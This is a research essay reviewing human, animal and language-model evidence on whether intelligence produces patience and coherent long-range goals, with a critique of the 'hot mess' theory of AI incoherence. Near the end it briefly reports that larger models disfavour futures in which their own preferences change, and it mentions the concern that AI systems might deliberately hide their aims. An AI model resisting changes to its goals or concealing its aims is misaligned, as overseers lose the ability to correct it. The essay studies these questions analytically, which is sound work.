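A driver who finds the work worse than he expected may be right to quit, even with a debt to repay, so leaving early is not always a failure to carry out a plan. Burks and colleagues suggest that abler trainees foresaw more accurately whether they could put up with irregular hours and weeks away from home. Abler drivers may also have been better at the job, because a driver has to work backwards every day from a delivery time, allowing for distance, traffic and the legal limits on driving hours. Both explanations fit the finding that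 Hit 15 scores predicted resignations and dismissals, and neither requires abler drivers to have more willpower.

### Test scores within families

The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth has followed 12,686 Americans who were aged 14 to 22 in 1979. In 1980, 94% of them took aptitude tests that the US military uses for recruitment. In a 2005 draft of their paper, Benjamin and colleagues compared the scores with what people later reported about their money and health. More than half of the participants had a brother or sister in the survey, so the researchers could compare siblings who grew up in the same home. They also held family income constant, using up to 18 years of data.

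| Outcome | Share of people | Change for each extra 10 percentile points on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Assets worth more than debts | 66% | +1.5 points |
| Owns shares, bonds or mutual funds | 20% | +2 points |
| Smokes daily | 28% | −1.3 points |
| Obese | 16% | No clear difference |

If the relationship is linear, someone at the 90th percentile of cognitive ability is about 10 percentage points less likely to smoke daily than a sibling at the 10th. Adjusting for income reduced the links considerably. Comparing siblings reduced them little further, except for obesity, so family background probably explains little of what remains. Mathematical scores seemed to matter more than verbal ones for everything except owning shares and bonds, but these differences could generally be due to chance.

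Benjamin and colleagues chose these outcomes because economists had attributed them to short-run impatience or excessive dislike of small risks, but the survey analysis included no measure of either. People with higher scores might smoke less because they know more about the dangers, or because fewer of their friends smoke. Higher scorers were also more likely to save little when young and more later, which makes sense for someone who expects to earn more in middle age. Patience alone would lead people to save more at every age, so this pattern looks more like planning around future income.

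### Soldiers and lump sums

In the early 1990s, the US military was shrinking and offered people who left a choice between a lump sum and an annuity, a smaller payment every year. Pleeter and Warner (2001), in *The Personal Discount Rate*, used the choices of more than 65,000 people to estimate how steeply they discounted the future.

Patterson, Petkun and Skimmyhorn (2025), in *Bonuses, Buy-outs, and Worker Sorting in the Public Sector*, describe the offer to a soldier with seven years of service. He could take slightly more than a year's salary at once, or 17.5% of his salary every year for 14 years, twice his length of service. The annual payments added up to almost two and a half years' salary. If the lump sum was 1.05 times his salary and the first annual payment came immediately, the two offers were worth the same at a discount rate of about 17.5% a year. Anyone with a lower discount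 rate should have taken the annual payments.

Most people took the lump sum, which saved taxpayers $1.7 billion. In the army, more than 90% of enlisted soldiers and 57% of officers took it. Pleeter and Warner estimated that individual discount rates ranged from 0 to over 30%. Officers and people with more education had lower rates, and rates also varied with scores on the military's ability test.

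These rates may partly reflect people's circumstances rather than their patience. Someone who is leaving the military earlier than planned may need cash to move house and look for work. The military later offered members in their fifteenth year of service $30,000 at once in return for a smaller pension. These members had years of warning and were not losing their jobs. Economists estimated average discount rates of only about 6% to 9% from their choices.

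Patterson and colleagues looked directly at how soldiers of different ability responded to money. The army pays bonuses to soldiers who sign up for another term, and it sets the amounts by occupation, rank and length of service, not by ability. The amounts change often, so the researchers could compare similar soldiers who happened to receive different offers. They analysed about 1.8 million decisions between 1997 and 2015. Their main estimate of how much a $10,000 bonus raised the chance of re-enlisting, in percentage points, was

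6.2 − 0.07 × score

where the score is the soldier's percentile on the aptitude test that the Youth Survey also used. The bonus raised the chance by 4.8 points for a soldier at the 20th percentile and by 2.1 points for one at the average of 58. Above the 80th percentile, it had no detectable effect. Low scorers also responded more strongly to offers of early retirement benefits, which paid them to leave.

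Low scorers were thus more willing than high scorers to change their plans for cash, whether the army wanted them to stay or to go. Impatience would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of cash or a weaker attachment to the army. High scorers could also expect to earn more as civilians, so $10,000 may have mattered less to them. In an earlier draft, Patterson, Petkun and Skimmyhorn (2021) reported suggestive evidence that neither access to credit nor discount rates explained the pattern, but the 2025 draft lists both among the possible explanations. There is strong evidence that low scorers respond more to cash, but only weak evidence about the reason.

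More able soldiers were also less likely to re-enlist, by about one percentage point for every 10 points on the test, although more able truck drivers were more likely to stay. These results are compatible because a soldier who leaves at the end of a term has kept his commitment, and civilian employers reward ability more than the army does. A driver who leaves in the fifth month has given up before the year is over and owes the company money. Length of service alone is therefore a poor measure of whether people carry out their plans.

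### Retirement savings

Testing whether patience connects ability with saving requires measuring all three in the same people. Goda, Levy and colleagues (2015) did this with 2,317 Americans in *The Role of Time Preferences and Exponential-Growth Bias in Retirement Savings*. They estimated β and δ from hypothetical choices with a one-year wait that began either today or a year later. They measured ability with five reasoning problems, and exponential-growth bias with five questions about compound interest, on which participants earned money for accurate answers.

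The participants had saved an average of about $133,000 for retirement, though 31% had saved nothing. People with a δ one standard deviation higher had saved about $20,400 more. Savings were about $12,700 lower for each additional standard deviation of present bias, and $13,400 lower for each additional standard deviation of exponential-growth bias. These are the differences after controlling for income, education, age, ability and many other characteristics. Ability had a weaker independent link to savings, about $9,000 per standard deviation, which was significant only by a loose standard.

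In a later version of the study, *Predicting Retirement Savings Using Survey Measures of Exponential-Growth Bias and Present Bias*, Goda, Levy and colleagues (2018) estimated differences in retirement savings at age 65. One standard deviation more present bias was associated with about $19,000 (10%) less in savings, and one standard deviation more exponential-growth bias with about $20,000 (11%) less.

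The 2015 estimates allow a rough calculation of how ability might lead to savings. People with ability one standard deviation higher had long-run patience (δ) that was 0.017 higher, or 2.4% of the average. A 1% higher δ goes with about $800 more in savings, so ability one standard deviation higher goes with about $1,900 more through long-run patience. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

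| Possible route from ability to savings | Savings per standard deviation of ability |
|---|---|
| Better understanding of compound growth | +$2,600 |
| More long-run patience (higher δ) | +$1,900 |
| Slightly lower β | −$900 |
| Other differences between abler and less able people | +$9,000 |

On these figures, long-run patience accounts for about 15% of the link between ability and savings among people with similar incomes and education. The true share could be much larger, because a few survey questions are an imprecise measure of patience. Goda and colleagues estimated that eliminating both biases would raise retirement savings by 12%, or by as much as 70% after correcting for measurement error. Both estimates assume that the biases cause people to save less, which a survey cannot establish.

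People with higher cognitive ability had a slightly lower β in this sample, whereas truck drivers with higher ability had a higher one. The average β here was 1.03, so the more able people may simply have answered more consistently and ended up closer to 1. Either way, the result does not support the idea that ability helps people save by reducing their present bias. Present bias also did not predict whether people had any retirement savings; only δ did.

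### How well discount rates predict behaviour

Patience predicts single habits less well than it predicts retirement savings, which are the sum of thousands of decisions. In *Individual Laboratory-Measured Discount Rates Predict Field Behavior* (2008), Chabris, Laibson and colleagues estimated the discount rates of 555 people from 27 choices between money now and more money later. They compared the rates with 15 behaviours that trade off the present against the future, including smoking, exercise, flossing and paying credit card bills. No correlation exceeded 0.28, and many were close to zero. In the largest of their three samples, less patient people even followed their doctors' prescriptions more carefully.

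Chabris and colleagues argue that weak correlations are to be expected, because each habit has many causes that have nothing to do with patience. Whether someone smokes depends partly on the tobacco tax where she lives, for example. These other influences tend to cancel out when researchers add many habits together. If each of n behaviours correlates at r with patience, and at c with each of the others, their sum correlates with patience at

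n × r / √(n + n × (n − 1) × c)

If 14 behaviours each had a correlation of 0.10 with discount rates and 0.05 with one another, their combined score would have a correlation of 0.29 with discount rates, nearly three times that of a single behaviour. In a sample of 126 people, combined scores correlated more strongly with discount rates than single behaviours did, at 0.38 for four health behaviours. But in the largest sample, with 326 people and 14 behaviours, the correlation for the combined score was as low as 0.09.

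Chabris and colleagues conclude that discount rates typically predicted behaviour better than other characteristics did, including cognitive ability. Their evidence for the comparison with ability is mixed and comes from only two samples. In the smaller one, with 103 people, discount rates explained on average only 0.4 percentage points more of the variation in weight and in exercise than ability did. But they explained 6.9% of the variation in a score combining the two, against less than 1% for ability. In the other sample, with 326 people, ability explained more of the variation in individual behaviours on average, and ability and discount rates predicted the combined score about equally well. Discount rates did well for a measure based on 27 questions, given that the ability tests had 682 questions in one sample and 441 in the other.

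Arfer and Luhmann (2017), in *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, tested how well a person's patience predicts behaviour the researcher has not seen. This is a harder test than a correlation, which describes people whose behaviour the researcher already knows. They fitted their models to part of a sample, used them to predict the behaviour of the rest, and repeated this until they had a prediction for everyone.

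In their first study, 181 online workers took three kinds of patience test and answered questions about their health and finances. People's scores were fairly stable, with correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 between tests a month apart, but they predicted health and finances no better than guesses that ignored patience. The second study used the Youth Survey, whose interviewers had asked participants in 2006, when they were in their forties, how much extra they would need to wait a month or a year for a $1,000 prize. Among the 7,127 people who gave usable answers, patience was linked to most of the 40 outcomes. Yet a model using patience predicted whether people smoked with 72.7% accuracy, while guessing "non-smoker" every time would have been right for the 72.8% who did not smoke. The largest improvement was for having a retirement account, where accuracy rose from 52% to 57%.

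This test can miss differences that matter. Suppose 20% of the most patient people and 35% of the least patient people smoke. The best guess for everyone is still "non-smoker", so knowing a person's patience does not improve accuracy, even though the least patient people are almost twice as likely to smoke. Ability scores would fail for the same reason. In Benjamin and colleagues' sibling estimates, even a person with the lowest possible score has only about a 35% chance of smoking daily. Arfer and Luhmann's result is a good reason not to use a patience test to judge individuals, but it is weaker evidence that patience has no effect on behaviour.

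They also tested whether time inconsistency predicts behaviour better than patience does, as theories of self-control imply. The online workers answered each set of questions twice, once with the earlier payment today and once with every payment delayed by a month. Using both scores did not improve the predictions. On all three kinds of test, the people who became less patient when payments were delayed outnumbered those who became more patient, which is the opposite of present bias. Goda and colleagues found a link between present bias and savings, but their sample was nearly 13 times as large and their outcome accumulates over a working life.

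### Ability, conscientiousness and self-control

Conscientiousness, like ability, could help people finish what they start. In Jagelka's Canadian data, conscientiousness predicted discount rates, while ability mainly predicted how often students made mistakes. So if persistence depends on preferences, conscientiousness should matter more than ability.

In 2019, Angela Duckworth and colleagues published a study of 11,258 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Cognitive ability was the best predictor of academic and military grades. Physical fitness and grit, a self-reported tendency to keep working towards long-term goals, better predicted who completed the initial training and who graduated four years later.

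The academy admits only strong applicants, so its cadets differ less in ability than the general population does, which makes ability look less important. Applicants with lower test scores may also need other strengths to get in, which would explain why abler cadets had slightly less grit on average, even if abler people outside the academy do not. The truck drivers were selected less strictly, and among them IQ predicted staying even with personality held constant. The work also differed, since cadets in initial training have to follow orders and endure hardship, while drivers have to organise their own time.

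Self-control also predicts health and savings over longer periods. Terrie Moffitt and colleagues followed about 1,000 children from Dunedin, New Zealand, to age 32 and reported in 2011 that those with better self-control grew up to have better health, fewer money problems and fewer criminal convictions. Intelligence and social class did not explain the differences. The study measured self-control by combining reports from parents, teachers, observers and the children themselves over several years. This measure was much more thorough than one set of choices about money, which may partly explain why it predicted adult life better than discount rates usually do.

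## Inferring from people to other intelligent agents

People with higher cognitive ability are somewhat more willing to wait for larger rewards and tend to save more for retirement. These correlations do not show that intelligence itself produces coherent long-range goals in any sufficiently intelligent agent. An agent has such a goal if it keeps working towards a distant outcome and does not undo with one choice what it gained by another. Much thinking about artificial intelligence starts from the idea that intelligence does produce such goals. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, pointed out that most work on the risks of very capable AI systems assumes they will pursue their goals coherently.

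The human evidence supports this conclusion only if four other things are true. Ability must cause patience, and experiments have not settled whether it does. It must cause patience by making people look further ahead, not only by preventing mistakes on a choice list. Patience must lead to long-range goals. And a pattern found by comparing people must also hold when intelligence grows in an agent built quite differently.

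### How intelligence could lengthen an agent's horizon

An agent cannot choose an outcome that it cannot foresee. John Rae made an early version of this point in 1834, when he traced saving partly to people's intellectual powers. Suppose a farmer can have either one huge harvest that wears out the soil or thirty decent ones. If he doesn't understand how soil wears out, he sees only a larger harvest and a smaller one. He takes the larger, though he may care about his old age as much as a farmer who does understand.

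Far-sighted behaviour can come from inherited habit as well as from foresight. Young squirrels, for example, bury nuts before they have lived through a winter. But an inherited habit works only in situations the species has met many times, while foresight also works in new ones.

To reach a distant aim, an agent also needs the skill to work out which steps must come first and to notice when the plan has gone wrong. Among the trainee truck drivers, skill at the planning game Hit 15 did not predict patience, but it predicted who stayed in the job. Planning skill may therefore help people carry out long-range aims without making them more patient.

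Errors do more damage the longer a plan is. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that errs in 4% of steps, about the average rate in Jagelka's Canadian choice data, completes the plan 13% of the time (0.96⁵⁰). One that errs in 1% of steps completes it 61% of the time. The calculation is the same for any goal, so the more accurate agent will look more coherent whatever it is pursuing. Most real plans leave room for repairing mistakes, which narrows the gap, though a more intelligent agent should also be better at repairing them.

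### What patience does not supply

In the formula V = A × δᵗ, δ sets how much value a reward loses with delay, but it doesn't determine A, the reward's value without delay. People who discount the future equally can therefore have different goals. Two people with the same δ could devote their lives to the same forest, one to preserve it and the other to turn it into pasture.

Coherence does not require patience either. Ben values a reward next week at 0.8 of the same reward today, but he never reverses a choice. He makes no mistake that greater intelligence could correct, so being more intelligent would only make him better at getting what he wants this week.

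Acting on most distant goals still requires patience. Ben values a reward a year away at about a hundred-thousandth of its amount, so he will never start a project that takes a year to produce a reward. If intelligence raised his δ, it would turn his short-range goals into long-range ones. This is a fair reply, but it assumes that intelligence changes δ. Jagelka's results suggest instead that ability mostly affects how often people choose what they already prefer.

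If intelligence serves goals without supplying them, its effect on patience has a ceiling. Once an agent makes no mistakes, its choices reveal its true preferences, and more intelligence cannot make them more patient. One defense of the inference from people to other agents is Gabaix and Laibson's theory that people undervalue future rewards because they foresee them imprecisely. An agent with better foresight would then act as if it cared more about the future, and its actions are what matter to anyone it affects. But the ceiling remains, because a person whose true discount rate is 20% a year would still discount at 20% with perfect foresight.

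Another objection is that people share motives that other intelligent agents may lack. Whatever their ability, nearly all people want food, safety, company and a bearable old age, and money that arrives later can help with all of these. The human correlation between ability and patience may therefore not hold as intelligence increases in an agent without these motives. Even among people, a correlation across individuals may not predict what happens when one individual changes. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have practised more, but any one typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up.

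In chess programs, a narrow kind of intelligence has grown without human motives. Programmers have made them vastly stronger over the decades, and none has acquired an aim beyond winning the game. However, stronger programs do pursue checkmate over more moves. This fits the reply that foresight, planning and accuracy are useful for almost any aim. These abilities should therefore help an agent pursue its aims further ahead, whatever its motives, but they do not give it a reason to care about anything outside its task.

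The link between ability and patience in humans is also weak, so it is a poor guide to agents far outside the human range. With a correlation of 0.23 and a linear relationship, a person four standard deviations above average in ability (about one person in 30,000) should be about 0.9 standard deviations above average in patience. Roughly 18% of the general population is more patient than that. Researchers have almost no data on people of even higher ability, and the relationship may not stay linear.

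A weak correlation between cognitive ability and patience can still reflect a real causal effect, because many other things affect people's patience. An AI system might also exceed people in ability by far more than people exceed one another, so a small effect per unit of ability could add up to a large one. Human data are not enough to establish this, but other species and AI systems offer more direct evidence.

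### Chimpanzees, crows and 36 species

Michael Beran and William Hopkins published a study of 40 chimpanzees in 2018. Each animal chose between a little food now and more food later. If it chose the larger amount, the pieces arrived one at a time, and it had to leave them alone until the last one came. Beran and Hopkins also estimated the chimpanzees' g from a set of tests covering skills such as comparing quantities and following another individual's gaze.

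Chimpanzees with more self-control did better across 13 measures. *Waiting for a better possibility*, a later study of self-control in crows and their relatives, cites this result as evidence that the link between self-control and intelligence extends beyond humans. But g was most closely related to how well the chimpanzees waited once they had chosen to, not to how often they chose to. Those with higher g were better at keeping to a plan rather than more patient. This is stronger evidence that intelligence helps agents carry out their aims than that it makes them value the future more.

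The study tested only 40 animals, so a measured correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.6. The waits were also short, and the reward was in view. An animal can leave a growing pile of food alone without having any plan for next month. Chimpanzees also share much of their evolutionary history with people, so they are weak evidence about agents with very different motives.

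Evan MacLean and colleagues compared a much wider range of animals in 2014, testing 567 individuals from 36 species on two tasks. In one, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it. Searching the old place counted as an error. In the other, the animal learned to reach round the side of an opaque cylinder to get food inside. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and an animal that reached straight for the visible food bumped into the wall. Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. The size of a species' social groups did not predict it strongly.

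Both tasks measure whether an animal can hold back a movement for a second or two. Neither offers a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Beran objected in *The comparative science of "self-control"* (2015) that the results therefore give no insight into how self-control evolved. Brain volume is also only a rough stand-in for intelligence.

In birds, the abilities to hold back a movement and to wait for a better reward do not always go together. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds hold back a movement as well as great apes do, although their brains are far smaller. Parrots tolerate long delays for better food but do poorly on the cylinder task, which led researchers to question, in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, whether the task is a good test.

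The link with brain size may not hold across mammals either. *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) reanalysed data from the task with the moved food. Only monkeys and apes did better than chance, and brain size predicted their scores but not those of other mammals. The data included only three species of birds, too few to tell much about birds in general.

Species may also differ in patience because of how they live. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* notes that animals that store food must refrain from eating it at once. Natural selection could have made such species better at waiting without making them more intelligent in other ways. If so, comparing species will not show how intelligence alone affects patience.

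### Offering language models money later

AI systems are the best available example of agents whose abilities have grown without evolution. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train it on vast amounts of human writing and then adjust it, often using people's ratings of its answers. Researchers offer models the same choices they offer people and treat the option a model prints as its choice.

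Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, offered language models sums of up to $1,000 over delays from one month to 50 years, and every model discounted more steeply than people do. Later experiments mostly found models more patient than people. Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven models how much money in one year, and in ten years, would be as good as $100 now. The median answers were $105 and $259. The medians for the models and people from 53 countries combined were $200 and $1,000.

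Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared models of different sizes. They offered each model a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model would pick half the time. Dividing $1,000 by that sum gives the fraction of value that remains after the delay, and plotting this fraction against the delay gives a discount curve.

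As models got larger, the hyperbolic formula fitted these curves better and the exponential formula fitted them worse. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, because hyperbolic curves fall slowly at long delays. But a hyperbolic shape alone does not show how patient a model is, because patience also depends on the discount rate, k. A hyperbolic curve with k at 0.01 per month leaves 62.5% of a reward's value after five years, while one with k at 0.5 leaves 3%.

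Hyperbolic discounting is also a poor fit for coherent long-range goals, since hyperbolic discounters can reverse their choices as the dates approach. If larger models discounted as these curves suggest, they would be *more* prone to abandoning plans. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded models whose answers produced no consistent curve from the main analysis, so the comparison understates how disorderly the choices were overall.

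*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found much less order in models' choices between a smaller sum today and about $25, $55 or $85 later. An orderly chooser should wait more often when the extra money is greater or the delay is shorter. Most models did not follow this pattern, including several that reason at length before answering.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, separated patience from planning. On 27 standard questions about money now or later, the models they tested had a discount rate (k) below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, a reward of 100 in 30 days was worth at least 87 to the models and about 72 to people. Reasoning in writing first strengthened present bias in a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) but made one with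 8 billion unusually patient.

Researchers ran 960 prompts about an investment on 30 language models. One option paid $20,000 in six months and the other paid between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. The main model studied, a small one called Qwen3-4B, still picked the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and several versions of Claude, chose at least 95% of the time the option that met the deadline. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

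The better models were thus better at planning, in the sense of matching means to ends. Patience did not indicate this skill, since the small model had a steady preference when the prompt gave no deadline but could not use a deadline when there was one. The researchers could also change this model's preference without making it more capable. Adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity multiplied the relative odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4. Patience and ability can therefore vary independently, at least in a model.

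Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, looked for patience in a longer task, a simulated job search. Each day an unemployed worker receives a benefit and a job offer, and accepting the offer means earning that wage every day from then on. Suppose the benefit is 50 a day and each offer is equally likely to be 100 or 200. A worker who turns down 100 loses money now in the hope of earning 200 later. If she is certain to survive, waiting is worthwhile when her daily discount factor δ is above 0.5. The lowest wage she accepts is therefore evidence of her patience.

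Larger models more often had a clear lowest wage they would accept, while the smallest almost always accepted any offer. More capable models therefore chose more consistently, at least among those with 7 to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Reasoning training did not always go with greater consistency, since two versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 trained to reason at length chose less consistently than the ordinary version.

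The average δ mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.8. Even 0.8 is very low when each period in the task is a day, because it makes a payment 30 days away worth about a tenth of a percent of its amount. The prompt told the models to maximise lifetime income, so a model that followed the instruction should have discounted future pay only for the stated chance of dying each day. A model that accepted a poor wage may therefore have planned badly rather than been impatient.

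### Why a stated choice may be borrowed

A model trained on human writing has very likely processed many descriptions of people choosing between sooner and later rewards, including textbook accounts of hyperbolic discounting. When asked to make such a choice, it may give the answer that a person would give, or one that a textbook recommends. Larger models predict text better, so their answers could be more human-like without any difference in how they weigh the future. That would explain why the hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better.

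In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), researchers asked a model why it had changed its choice. The model had taken the earlier payment until it fell to 16 cents, then switched to waiting three weeks for 20 cents. It answered that humans tend to value rewards this way and named hyperbolic discounting as the common pattern. A person asked the same question would talk about wanting the money. The model's explanation may not reflect what produced its choice, but it shows that the model could draw on the literature about such experiments while taking part in one.

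Models can also answer by doing arithmetic rather than by expressing a preference. The median model in Erdem and Ashok's study asked for $259 in ten years, which is what $100 grows to at 10% compound interest, so some of the models' apparent patience may come from correctly applying a conventional interest rate. Erdem and Ashok also report that four models had a δ above 1, which would mean that rewards gained value with delay. This is impossible under their formula, which gives a δ between 0.88 and 0.97 for the range of the models' answers. The formula and answers do allow a β above 1, so the report may have confused the two.

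Studies of risk suggest the same. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) proposes that newer models choose more consistently between a gamble and a sure sum because they have become better at applying one simple rule, picking whichever option pays more on average, and not because they have acquired a stable attitude to risk. The models' written reasoning could be used to test this, provided that it reflects how they reach their answers.

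Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that more capable models answered questions about preferences more like humans and questions about judging evidence more correctly. They gave 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, six questions about preferences and ten about judging evidence, and asked each question 100 times. Claude 2 mostly gave the typical human answer to one of the preference questions, while the larger, newer Claude 3 Opus did so for four. On the evidence questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly correct on two and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten.

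At least four of the six preference questions concerned gambles or the framing of choices, not waiting, so this is indirect evidence about patience. But it counts against the idea that greater intelligence brings every kind of choice closer to the economists' ideal. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on people's ratings makes models' preferences more human-like. Erdem and Ashok found that the models' answers most resembled those of Tanzanians, and suggest this is because companies hire many raters in East Africa. A match with one country out of 53 is weak evidence, especially since the comparison was mostly about risk.

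The prompt can affect a model's choice as much as the training text does. In the job-search study, many models recognised the task as a famous economic problem, so Cook and colleagues also described the same problem as selling an asset. Compared with the asset wording, the job-search wording raised the estimated δ of Mistral Small 3.1 by 0.46 but lowered that of Phi 4 by 0.38. Differences this large on the same problem make it hard to say that either model has a discount rate of its own. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found similar instability in 12 models' attitudes to risk. The models rejected options that were worse in every respect, but their preferences changed with the prompt. The researchers could also train a model to have whatever attitude to risk they chose.

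A model that answers a prompt about $100 in a month neither waits nor receives the money. Researchers can test people's time consistency by asking them again when the date arrives, but this does not work for an unchanged model. Nothing has happened to the model in between, so asking again only gives another draw from the same distribution of answers. Researchers can write "four weeks have passed" in the prompt, but this only tests how the model responds to that statement.

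Mazeika and colleagues argue that models do more than repeat scattered opinions. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world. Random opinions should produce many cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. When asked open questions, the largest models named the outcome they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. Larger models also ranked futures in which their own preferences had changed lower, as one would expect of an agent with lasting goals.

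This is good evidence that larger models rank outcomes more consistently, but it does not show where the rankings come from. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the rankings of different models became more alike as the models grew, probably because they had trained on overlapping text. A consistent ranking learned from text can still guide what a model does, so its origin may not matter much to people affected by the model's actions. It does matter to the argument about intelligence, because if larger models absorb the same values from the same text, then the values come from the text and greater capability helps the models learn them.

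### Do more capable systems behave more coherently?

Sohl-Dickstein proposed in his 2023 essay that intelligence has the opposite effect and tends to make an agent's behaviour less coherent. He called this the "hot mess theory of intelligence". Pursuing one well-defined goal severely restricts behaviour, and he thought that a more complex agent would find it harder to meet that restriction.

He tested the idea with 15 people. Four of them listed 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, famous humans, and institutions. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by how well a single consistent set of goals could explain their behaviour. None of them knew the hypothesis. Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

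The survey measures the opinions of only 11 people. They may also have seen more contradictions in governments than in beetles because they know more about governments. One commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique of later work on the theory, thought that the people in the survey were judging something meaningful, and agreed that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is more capable. Another replied that the survey question mixed at least two meanings of coherence. Google also affects the world far more than it did when it was that small, and *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that a system's influence matters more than its coherence.

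In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2026) gave AI models each problem at least 30 times and split the models' errors into two parts. *Bias* is the part that repeats, as when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. *Variance* is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The paper defines incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. The tests included science questions, general knowledge and software repair.

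For software, they ran automatic tests on the repaired code and scored each test as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a model passes a test with probability p, the definitions give

error = 1 − p
bias² = (1 − p)²
variance = p × (1 − p)

so that the variance share is p × (1 − p) / (1 − p), which is just p.

| Attempts that pass the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share ("incoherence") |
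|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Therefore, on any single test, a model that succeeds more often will score as more incoherent, even if its results don't vary more. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* similarly objects that a rock is perfectly coherent by this measure, because it always does the same thing, while a model with tiny errors is incoherent if most of them are random. It also criticizes the experiments for assuming that AI systems don't deliberately hide their aims.

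Hägele and colleagues' main finding is that incoherence rose across all the tasks with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Because harder problems take longer, they also compared attempts at the same problem. Longer-than-average attempts were markedly more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally successful. This comparison covered leading models from 2025 and the Qwen3 family.

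Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions but more incoherent on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. These results don't support a general law that intelligence makes agents more incoherent or less. Because the questions had known right answers, the results show how models miss a target that someone else has set, not whether models have long-term goals of their own.

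One experiment came closer to the pursuit of a goal by training small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. Each model then took 2,048 steps by itself. Larger models ended up nearer to the target, but as model size increased, bias (systematic error) fell much faster than variance (inconsistent error). The largest model had only about 5 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a commercial model, so the result may not carry over to commercial models.

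An agent can also reduce its variance without becoming more intelligent, by trying several times and averaging the results. When Hägele and colleagues averaged a model's answers to science questions, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions because an agent can answer the same question repeatedly. An agent can seldom do this with a plan that takes years, because each step changes the starting point for the next.
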